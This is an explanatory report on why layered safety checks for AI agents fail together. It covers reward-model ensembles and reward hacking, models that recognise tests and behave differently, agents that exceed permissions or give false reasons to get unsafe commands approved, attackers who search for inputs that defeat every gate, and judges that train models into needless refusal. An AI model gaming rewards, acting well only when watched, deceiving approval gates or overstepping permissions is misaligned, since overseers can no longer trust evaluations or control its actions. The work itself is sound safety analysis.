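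A worst-case guarantee also needs a stated scope. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) notes that if anything could be true of untested situations, every policy that might encounter them looks equally bad in the worst case. Such a standard can't help a developer choose between two systems.

Yang warns companies not to treat the measured overlaps between gates as protection against attacks aimed at actions the gates all miss. An agent that proposed only the seven unsafe actions missed by both the rules and the Opus judge would get past them every time, even though their joint miss rate was 1.3%.

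### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also succeed without knowing anything about the gates. If the joint miss rate is 1.3% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.013)^100 ≈ 73%.

For ten attempts it is 12%.

The attempts may not be independent, however. The company stays safe only if it stops all of them, so they combine like required premises, and the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 1.3% to 100%. It is 1.3% if the gates give the same verdict on all 100 attempts, as fixed rules would if somebody submitted one command 100 times. To guarantee a total risk below 1% however the attempts depend on each other, the company would need a joint miss rate below 0.01% per attempt.

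In the example of the three filters, 100,000 random attempts would have a 63% chance of hitting the overlap at least once. After the first success, the attacker can reuse that request or share it. Only one person has to do the search, but the company then faces the risk from everyone who learns the result.

### Searching for high scores

The same problem arises without an attacker when developers search for outputs that score well. Many language models learn from a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that the reward model must not only predict existing ratings well but also be reliable for the outputs that training will favor. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the predicted score without a matching improvement in quality.

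One defence is to use several reward models and reward each answer by its lowest score. Suppose three reward models each wrongly give top marks to one answer in 100, and all three make this mistake together on one answer in 10,000. No good answer scores as high. A language model writes several answers, and the system returns the one with the best score. The table shows the chance that it returns a wrongly scored answer.

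| Number of answers | Using one reward model | Using the lowest of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 15% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 12,500 | almost 100% | 71% |

Taking the lowest score helps in every row because it removes errors that only one or two of the reward models make. Errors that all three share remain, and a longer search is more likely to find them.

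Training has a similar effect. Developers usually train a model to maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses the known solution to this problem. The ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

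Suppose the original model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 times, and every reward model scores it one point above all the other answers. With λ at 0.2, training multiplies the bad answer's odds by e^5, or about 148, so it appears about 1.5% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and it appears 69% of the time. If just one reward model scored the bad answer the same as the other answers, its lowest score would equal theirs, and training would leave its frequency at one in 10,000.

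*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) states that this protection holds as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the true reward. The lowest score then can't exceed the answer's true quality. It can still be too low, though, so training could make answers worse by replacing one with a true quality of 9 and a lowest score of 5 with one whose true quality and lowest score are both 7.

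### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues tested this approach with a language model of 1.4 billion parameters and groups of five smaller reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement, labelling the training data and measuring the final quality. In some experiments, the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human raters.

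They first had the language model write up to 12,500 answers to each question and picked the one with the highest combined score. Quality never fell as the number of answers grew when they used the lowest of the five scores, but it did fall when they used the average and some labels were wrong. Using a group of reward models improved quality by up to 30% or 75% over a typical single model, depending on the labels.

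It was harder to make training safe. Taking the lowest score reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it until the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found less reason for optimism. At each model size, they trained five base models from scratch that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. That test did not reveal how differently they would behave in a search. When two of the largest reward models from different base models picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time.

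The researchers then combined reward models in groups of five. The table gives results for the largest of these models, using groups with five different base models. Each figure is the share of cases in which an even larger reward model scored the chosen output higher than the original model's output.

| Scoring rule | Best of 64 summaries | Best of 32 assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 90.0% | 81.6% |
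| Average minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Median score | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Lowest score | 88.3% | 79.2% |
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |

Using the lowest score from five reward models worked better than using a single model, but Eisenstein and colleagues judged it "inferior to the alternatives" for combining scores overall. It did slightly better than averaging for summaries when the reward models were small. The larger reward model used to evaluate the outputs was trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the five models' errors. They detected more reward hacking with a different language model that was not trained on that data.

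Some errors survived because the reward models shared them. Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant replies in the human preference data, but in about 50% of the model's replies after training. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded general quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes few claims contains few mistakes.

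These last results come from groups that used the average score, so they are only indirect evidence about the minimum. Only three of the five reward models produced the full increase in lists when used alone, so taking the lowest score might have limited that increase. The evidence that the minimum would fail is stronger for the factual summaries. All five reward models led to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and taking the lowest score offers little protection against a change that all five reward.

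### What later work has added

Researchers still propose taking the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several reward estimates, citing Coste and colleagues. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared scoring rules directly and found little difference between them. Five reward models scored 32 attempted answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Ranking answers by their lowest score selected a correct answer for 13 problems, ranking by average score did so for 12, and using the best single reward model did so for 9, although 44 problems had at least one correct answer. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, and the one-problem difference between the lowest and average scores is no evidence for either rule.

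Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If three judges all give an essay 8 out of 10, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three overrated it by 3. The judges agree exactly in both cases. Finding the error takes evidence from outside the group, such as a calculation with a known answer.

They also show that the winning answer's average score is expected to overstate its quality by at most √(2v ln K), leaving aside any error that is the same for every answer. Here K is the number of answers and v is the variance of the error in the average score. The limit is 2.6 standard deviations for 32 answers and 4.3 for 12,500. It grows slowly, but it assumes that very large errors are no more common than in a bell curve. A rare blind spot shared by all the judges could easily break that assumption.

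Adding judges doesn't reliably improve training. In *EvoLM* (2026), training with one judge produced a model that scored 69.3%, while five ways of combining five judges, none of which took the minimum, gave 66.2% to 67.7%. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, likewise found that a simple average did no better than the best single judge. They got better results by giving more weight to confident judges and ignoring outputs on which the judges strongly disagreed. This can remove errors that some judges avoid, but Afrin and Shihab's argument implies that it can't remove errors they all make.

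A judge's accuracy can also decline during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which a weak judge marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. In another experiment, the trained model's outputs also fooled the judge researchers used as their standard of quality. However, models don't learn to exploit every weakness. When researchers gave judges eight biases, models learned to exploit only six.

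Judges can also share errors of excessive caution. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say they didn't know. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states that one model answered correctly, but a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. It could still name most of them when the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know".

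A majority vote of five equally strict judges caused the two models in the study to stop giving 85% and 95% of these answers. Taking the minimum would not have helped, since requiring all five judges to accept an answer rejects everything that a majority rejects. But when a judge wrongly accepted answers, Yue and Vance found that models mostly memorised those mistakes for the individual questions, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. A shared error therefore seems more dangerous in training when it affects a whole type of question or style of answer.

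### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural evaluations, in which developers observe what a model does in prepared situations, can all fail if the model recognises them and behaves differently. Suppose a developer runs three tests for a dangerous tendency. If a model with the tendency behaves as it would in ordinary use, it passes them 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, independently, so it passes all three 0.6% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that such a model recognises all tests of this kind and behaves well in them. The chance that it passes all three is then

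0.20 + 0.80 × 0.006 = 20.5%.

Test recognition has the same effect here as an unsound shared adjudicator. The result is more than twice the lowest of the three miss rates because those rates did not account for the common cause.

More tests of the same kind can't solve the problem. If the developer initially saw a 10% chance that the model was dangerous, and a safe model would always pass, three passes reduce that chance to 2.2%. If the model couldn't recognize tests, they would have reduced it to 0.07%. However many more tests the model passes, the chance stays at about 2.2%.

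Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use to 12 models and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best.

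Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. They cite experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity linked to test recognition, so recognition can matter. But other evidence suggests the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, meaning a difference in how readily they complied depending on whether they seemed to be observed. It also cites a finding that models' stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on what they did.

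Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences. So a developer who discovers that a model recognises tests knows the results are less informative, but not necessarily whether they overstate or understate the risk.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, are hard to interpret for this reason. After the Hugging Face incident, the company built an evaluation to test whether a model would exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. The test can therefore detect this behaviour in some models, but Astra's score could mean that it stays within its permissions more reliably,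 that it recognised the test, or some of both.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was updated six days after publication to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on test recognition. The card also reports on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how somebody will grade or reward it. Counting these cases gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises tests, since it may recognise one without writing so.

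Incidents can reveal problems that planned tests missed. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and did not attribute it to the models recognizing tests.

The same concern applies to AI control protocols, which are safeguards designed to work even if an AI system is uncooperative. Developers should assess the checks in such a protocol together, against deliberate attempts to defeat them, because each check's miss rate on accidental errors may be a poor guide to how the whole protocol would perform.

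### What an extra gate does to an attacker

Layers can still be useful. By the earlier theorem, adding a gate can't help an attacker when the inputs are fixed, either on the worst input or on average.

Extra gates can also make an attack take much longer. In the example of the three filters, somebody trying requests at random would need about 100 attempts on average to get past one filter and about 100,000 to get past all three. At one attempt a minute, that is less than two hours for one filter and 69 days for all three, and a long search gives the company more chances to notice. A request that defeats all three filters still exists, so the worst case is the same, but fewer people will find it. Xia's tailored attacks on the simulated power grid also succeeded less often when the gate had independent meters.

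Even a poor gate can contribute. Yang tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of unsafe actions by itself, but when added to any three of the four AI judges, it caught two or three unsafe actions that those judges had missed.

A company can lose these benefits if it weakens another gate in response, as in the earlier example of relaxed rules, and its average miss rate may not show the loss. Suppose a rule set misses 10 of 1,000 unsafe commands. It blocks all 100 commands that would delete backups, but it also blocks some useful maintenance. The company adds an AI judge, which catches eight of the ten misses. It then removes the rule about backups and relies on the judge, but the judge misses one of the 100 deletion commands.

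Adding the judge cut the number of commands that get through from ten in 1,000 to three, so the average miss rate fell from 1% to 0.3%. But one of the deletion commands can now get through, the first that could. An attacker who wants to destroy the backups is therefore better off than before, although someone who measured only the average miss rate would see an improvement.

A company may also use the extra protection to justify giving an agent more work. If the joint miss rate falls from 1% to 0.1% but the agent proposes 20,000 unsafe commands a year instead of 1,000, the number that get through rises from 10 to 20.

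Training can also cancel the benefit. If developers reward an agent whenever a new gate approves its actions, the agent may learn to propose actions that the gate wrongly approves. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the gate has changed the inputs. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that training models more conservatively on fixed data can increase reward hacking when they later learn from their own new outputs. In the paper's mathematical model, the damage grows disproportionately once the conservatism exceeds a certain level.

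## How to bound risk when checks are not independent

For the company with the server agent, multiplying the three gates' miss rates of 10%, 5% and 2% suggests that one unsafe command in 10,000 gets through, while taking the lowest rate alone gives an upper limit of one in 50. The company can narrow this gap by working out how the gates could fail together, testing them together and then attacking them.

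### Write down which failures cause harm together

An unsafe command runs if all three gates approve it. It also runs if it reaches the server without passing through the gates, for instance because an engineer copies the agent's script and runs it by hand. So

harm = (rule set misses and judge misses and reviewer misses) or bypass.

The gates are redundant, but the argument also requires that no unsafe command bypass them all. If 0.1% of unsafe commands do, improving the gates cannot bring the share that gets through below 0.1%.

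The company should do this separately for each kind of harm, because some gates can't detect some kinds at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates for an AI assistant. A user's direct attempt to manipulate the assistant gets past the model 40% of the time, and past the model and two filters 6% of the time. A request for documents the user has no right to read gets past all three every time, because none of them checks permissions. Of the assistant's four safeguards, only access control on the documents stops it.

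### State the range under unknown dependence

The Fréchet limits for the three gates are 0% and 2%, so adding the bypass gives a range of 0.1% to 2.1%.

The 2% is an estimate from a test in which the reviewer approved 20 of 1,000 unsafe commands. At 95% confidence, the reviewer's true miss rate could be as high as about 2.9%, and a cautious company would use that figure. The rest of the example uses 2% to keep the arithmetic simple.

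### List what the gates share

ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for Britain's nuclear inspectors, lists four main kinds of dependence. Components may share a location, a service (such as a power supply), a characteristic (such as their principle of operation), or a human error in design or maintenance. Similarly, software gates may receive commands from the same service, use models trained on similar data, or follow instructions written by the same engineer. Darapaneni and colleagues add language as another kind, since two filters that can't read Telugu in Latin script will both miss an attack written in it.

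Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to record by hand which people and equipment produced each piece of evidence. They suggest extracting these details automatically from the system that stores the documents.

The company's list might look like this, with invented probabilities:

| Shared weakness | Gates it defeats | Share of unsafe commands | Present in the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command bypasses the gates | All three | 0.1% | No |
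| The approval service displays a different command from the one that will run | All three | 0.2% | No |
| An outdated inventory lists live data as an old backup | All three | 0.7% | Yes |
| The agent gives a false but convincing reason | Judge and reviewer | 1.0% | Yes |

The last column determines how to use each number. The reviewer's measured 2% already includes mistakes caused by the inventory and by false reasons. It doesn't include bypasses or false displays, because the engineers fed the test commands directly to the gates. The company has to add 0.3% for those, which raises its upper limit to 2.3%.

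It can also make a best estimate. The rule set doesn't read the agent's reasons, so suppose it independently misses about 10% of the commands with false reasons. That contributes 0.1%. The gates' remaining mistakes, if independent, coincide on only about one unsafe command in 100,000. The total is then

0.1% + 0.2% + 0.7% + 0.1% = 1.1%.

This is 110 times the product of the three miss rates. Correcting the inventory would remove 0.7 percentage points, whereas adding a second AI judge that relied on the same inventory could remove at most about 0.1. If the company used a single beta factor for all shared failures, it could not tell from that factor which shared failure to work on.

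### Limits on what redundancy can justify

A list of shared weaknesses omits any that nobody thought of. Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for common faults, and nuclear regulators go further by capping the reliability an operator may claim.

According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014), operators should generally not claim that common causes defeat a redundant system less than once in 100,000 demands. ONR judged this to be the best figure that available data and methods could support for a simple system. For a complex or novel one, the limit may be one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. A 2026 consultation draft of the principles gives no figure in its passage on common causes, but it keeps the reasoning that possible common causes, rather than the number of redundant parts, limit overall reliability.

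The limits for software are stricter. ONR considers one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system. Without a strong enough justification, the claim should be no better than about three failures in ten demands. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who combine several low-integrity systems, each credited with a small reduction in risk. The combined claim for these systems should be no better than about one failure in ten demands.

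The whole protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. The operator typically multiplied a failure probability of one in 1,000 for the primary system by one in 10,000 for the secondary, and could defend this because the secondary was simple hardware. ONR says that, despite significant research, it "remains an open question" whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to justify multiplying. It usually expects a simple hardware backup instead, though it may accept two diverse computer systems after a special case-by-case review.

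The one in 10,000 that the company gets by multiplying equals the best claim ONR would accept for a single computer system built to nuclear standards. Although ONR did not write its limits for AI agents, this is a strong reason to doubt the figure for a list of patterns, a language model and a busy reviewer.

### Test all the gates on the same cases

The company can measure the joint miss rate directly by running all three gates on the same unsafe commands. Every gate has to judge every command, even one that another gate has already blocked. Production logs can't supply this evidence if the reviewer never receives the commands that the rule set blocks.

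Suppose the gates jointly miss none of 560 commands. Srivastava's formula for clean trials puts the upper limit on the joint miss rate, at 95% confidence, at

1 − 0.05^(1/560) = 0.53%.

Dividing three by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer. The result lowers the company's limit from 2% to about 0.5% without assuming anything about how the gates depend on each other, though the company still has to add the 0.3% for bypasses and false displays. To support the multiplied rate of one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 commands without a joint miss. For the same rate, ONR asks for about 46,000 failure-free tests, which gives 99% confidence. A 50% confidence level requires only about 7,000, but ONR allows that level for estimates in risk models and not for demonstrating safety.

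These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. ONR expects engineers to draw tests at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs, and to test the configuration that will operate. One test must not affect another. If the company's 560 commands are 50 commands with slight changes of wording, and the gates treat all versions of a command alike, they count as only about 50 tests and the limit rises to 5.8%. A clean result also doesn't limit how often someone could succeed by choosing commands to defeat the gates.

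The company can use the same data to measure what each gate adds. In Yang's study, the rules and four judges all missed the same two of 560 unsafe actions, which supports an upper limit of about 1.1% on the rate of joint misses. If a review doesn't count as a catch, removing the rules would raise the joint misses from two to 19, while removing any one judge would raise them to four at most. The company would still need some of the judges, since the rules alone missed 78. If two judges make the same mistakes, removing either one changes nothing because the other still catches the same actions. The company should therefore also test the effect of removing gates in groups, especially those that share a model or a source of data.

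### Attack the gates and report the result separately

How often two checks fail together on ordinary cases may be a poor guide to how often they fail together under attack. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) ranked 66 pairs of AI monitors by how often an attacker fooled both. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.135 with how often the pairs failed together on ordinary items, compared with 0.746 for whether the two monitors relied on the same source and −0.099 for whether they came from the same model family.

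The list of shared weaknesses is therefore a good starting point for the company's testers, who should try to falsify the inventory and the display and write persuasive reasons for harmful commands. In the study, a rule based on separate sources let through no unsafe items, while a rule based on separate model families let through 39.1%. However, the source rule also blocked 16.7% of good items, and its safety depended on fraud entering through a source, which happened in every group of monitors tested. The paper calls for three monitors with three independent records to guarantee protection against an attacker who can forge one record and persuade every model.

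Suppose testers who know the gates spend two weeks and find three commands that get through. Adding these to the 560 clean cases would give a miss rate of 3 in 563, or 0.5%, and hide that the three commands work every time. It is more informative to report the limit from ordinary cases alongside what the testers knew, how long they worked and what they found. If they find nothing, the company has learned something about how difficult an attack is, but it hasn't measured a probability.

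### Disagreement without an answer key

All these tests require someone to label each command as safe or unsafe. Once the agent is in use, the company may have thousands of verdicts but no labels. Disagreement between gates can still prove that one of them is performing badly.

Suppose the judge and the reviewer give opposite verdicts on 240 of 1,000 live commands. One of them must be wrong each time, so together they made at least 240 mistakes, and at least one of them made 120 or more. If the company requires each to be right 90% of the time, at least one has failed, although the company doesn't know which.

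*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this idea to verdicts with more than two options. The method checks every possible answer key and raises an alarm if none would let all the judges meet the standard. A companion paper, *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025), describes such alarms as having no false positives, which holds as long as every item has a correct answer.

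The worked example uses 25 comparisons between answers from two AI systems, A and B. A panel of people chose A five times and B ten times, and called ten ties. GPT-4 chose A four times and B 18 times, and called three ties. Suppose each judge correctly identified at least a share x of the true As, at least x of the true Bs and at least x of the true ties. GPT-4 was right about A at most four times and about ties at most three times, and the panel was right about B at most ten times. The true counts add up to 25, so 25x can't exceed 4 + 10 + 3 = 17, and x can't exceed 68%. Any standard above 68% would trigger a justified alarm.

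Corrada-Emmanuel reports a much lower threshold of 46%, but this appears to be a mistake. An answer key with 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties fits both sets of counts and would allow each judge to be correct on at least two thirds of every type. These counts would therefore not justify an alarm set at 50%.

With this method, agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, because judges that share a mistake can also give the same verdicts, as with Afrin and Shihab's essay scores. The company is most concerned about unsafe commands that every gate approves, and those produce no disagreement. It can use the alarm to find a failing gate, but it still needs labelled cases to put an upper bound on the joint miss rate.

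### Compare the rules by the information they need

The table applies each rule to the three gates.

| Rule | Information needed | Result for the three gates | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest part | Confidence in each part | 10% | Too cautious for redundant gates, too optimistic for required premises |
| Product | Separate miss rates and evidence of independence | 0.01% | Far too low if mistakes overlap |
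| Fréchet range | Separate miss rates for the inputs in use | 0% to 2% | Often too wide to guide a choice |
| Common-cause terms | Miss rates and a probability for each shared weakness | 1.1%, including 0.3% absent from the tests | Leaves out weaknesses nobody listed |
| Bayesian network | Each gate's miss rate under every combination of weaknesses | Depends on the inputs | Makes guesses look precise |

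A Bayesian network soon requires many probabilities. The company has three shared weaknesses, not counting bypasses, and the network needs a probability for each. It also needs four miss rates for the rule set, which two of the weaknesses affect, and eight each for the judge and the reviewer, which all three affect. That makes 23 numbers, even if the weaknesses arise independently. The effort is worthwhile when one result should change confidence in another, as when an unexpectedly clean test is a reason to doubt the test oracle. For three gates with a short list of shared weaknesses, adding separate terms is easier to check.

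Information about dependence can also justify a stronger claim. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a caregiver robot whose three layers must all work, with reliabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. Those figures alone guarantee that the whole system works at least 77% of the time, and assuming independence raises the figure only to 78.7%. If the second layer works 94% of the time when the first has worked, and the third works 96% of the time when both have, the system's reliability is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 85.7%. This calculation does not assume independence. In this example, a developer would gain much more from measuring the conditional rates than from arguing that the layers are independent.

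Whichever rule the company uses, it should report the inputs with the result. Bloomfield and Rushby give examples of harm from estimates expressed in words and in numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted "fair chance" differently. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather.

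### The price of requiring every approval

The share of safe commands that an all-must-pass rule blocks lies between the highest of the gates' separate false rejection rates and their sum.

In one of Yang's collections, Claude Opus wrongly flagged 18 of 379 safe actions, Claude Haiku 13 and Claude Sonnet 76. Requiring approval from all three would have blocked between 20% and 28% of safe actions. These rates are also unstable, since an earlier collection, recorded as using the same version of Sonnet, had only six false alarms.

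A fair test of an extra check has to hold the rate of false rejections constant. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set two monitors, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, to flag 1% of harmless requests each. When either monitor could block a request, the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless requests and missed 108 of the 344 requests they should have caught. When the pair was adjusted to flag only 1% of harmless requests, the misses rose to 163. Part of the second monitor's apparent benefit came from blocking more requests of every kind.

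Blocking a command can itself be dangerous. In Hobbs and colleagues' train control example, a monitor stops the train when it detects an unsafe command, but another train might then hit the stopped train. ONR similarly notes that adding pressure-relief valves increases the risk that one will open when it shouldn't.

Frequent false rejections also encourage people to work around the gates. Suppose the joint miss rate is 0.5%, but staff tired of delays waive 3% of the gates' rejections of unsafe commands. About 3.5% of unsafe commands then run, which is worse than using the reviewer alone with no waivers. The consultation draft of ONR's principles says that operators should control any veto of a safety function, and justify how many parts of a redundant system may be out of service and for how long. The company should likewise include waivers when it measures the joint miss rate.

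### When a weighted or two-stage decision is better

The command in the introduction scored 0.97, 0.91 and 0.6. It failed because its lowest score was below the threshold of 0.8, but its average is 0.83, so a rule that applied the same threshold to the average would allow it to run. Averaging is reasonable if the third gate judges the same question as the others and often gives harmless commands low scores. It would be a serious mistake if only the third gate had checked whether the directory held the last copy of the data.

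The weights given to each monitor also need testing. For WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaging the monitors' rankings of each request reduced misses from 163 to 133 at the same 1% false alarm rate. For gpt-oss-safeguard and a monitor called Latent Guard, averaging increased misses from 190 to 211. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, nearly all the rules for combining monitors differed only in how many good items they rejected once they were adjusted to the same level of safety. A company can therefore set the miss rate it will accept and then choose the rule that rejects the fewest good items.

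A two-stage decision sends rejected commands for a closer check instead of blocking them. Suppose the agent proposes 100,000 safe commands and 1,000 unsafe ones a year. The gates wrongly reject 3%, 6% and 3% of the safe commands. In the worst case, no two gates reject the same safe command, so the company loses 12,000 of them if it blocks every rejected command. With a joint miss rate of 0.5%, five unsafe commands run.

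The company could have an engineer try each rejected command on a copy of the server. Suppose this check approves 90% of the safe commands and 1% of the unsafe ones.

| Decision | Safe commands blocked | Unsafe commands run | Extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate must approve | 12,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected commands get a second check | 1,200 | 15 | 12,995 |

If each blocked safe command costs £20 and each check costs £5, the second stage saves about £151,000 a year but lets through ten more unsafe commands. The second stage is worthwhile if an unsafe command causes less than about £15,000 of damage on average. The company might therefore use it for commands it can easily reverse, and keep requiring every approval for commands that could destroy the only copy of its data.
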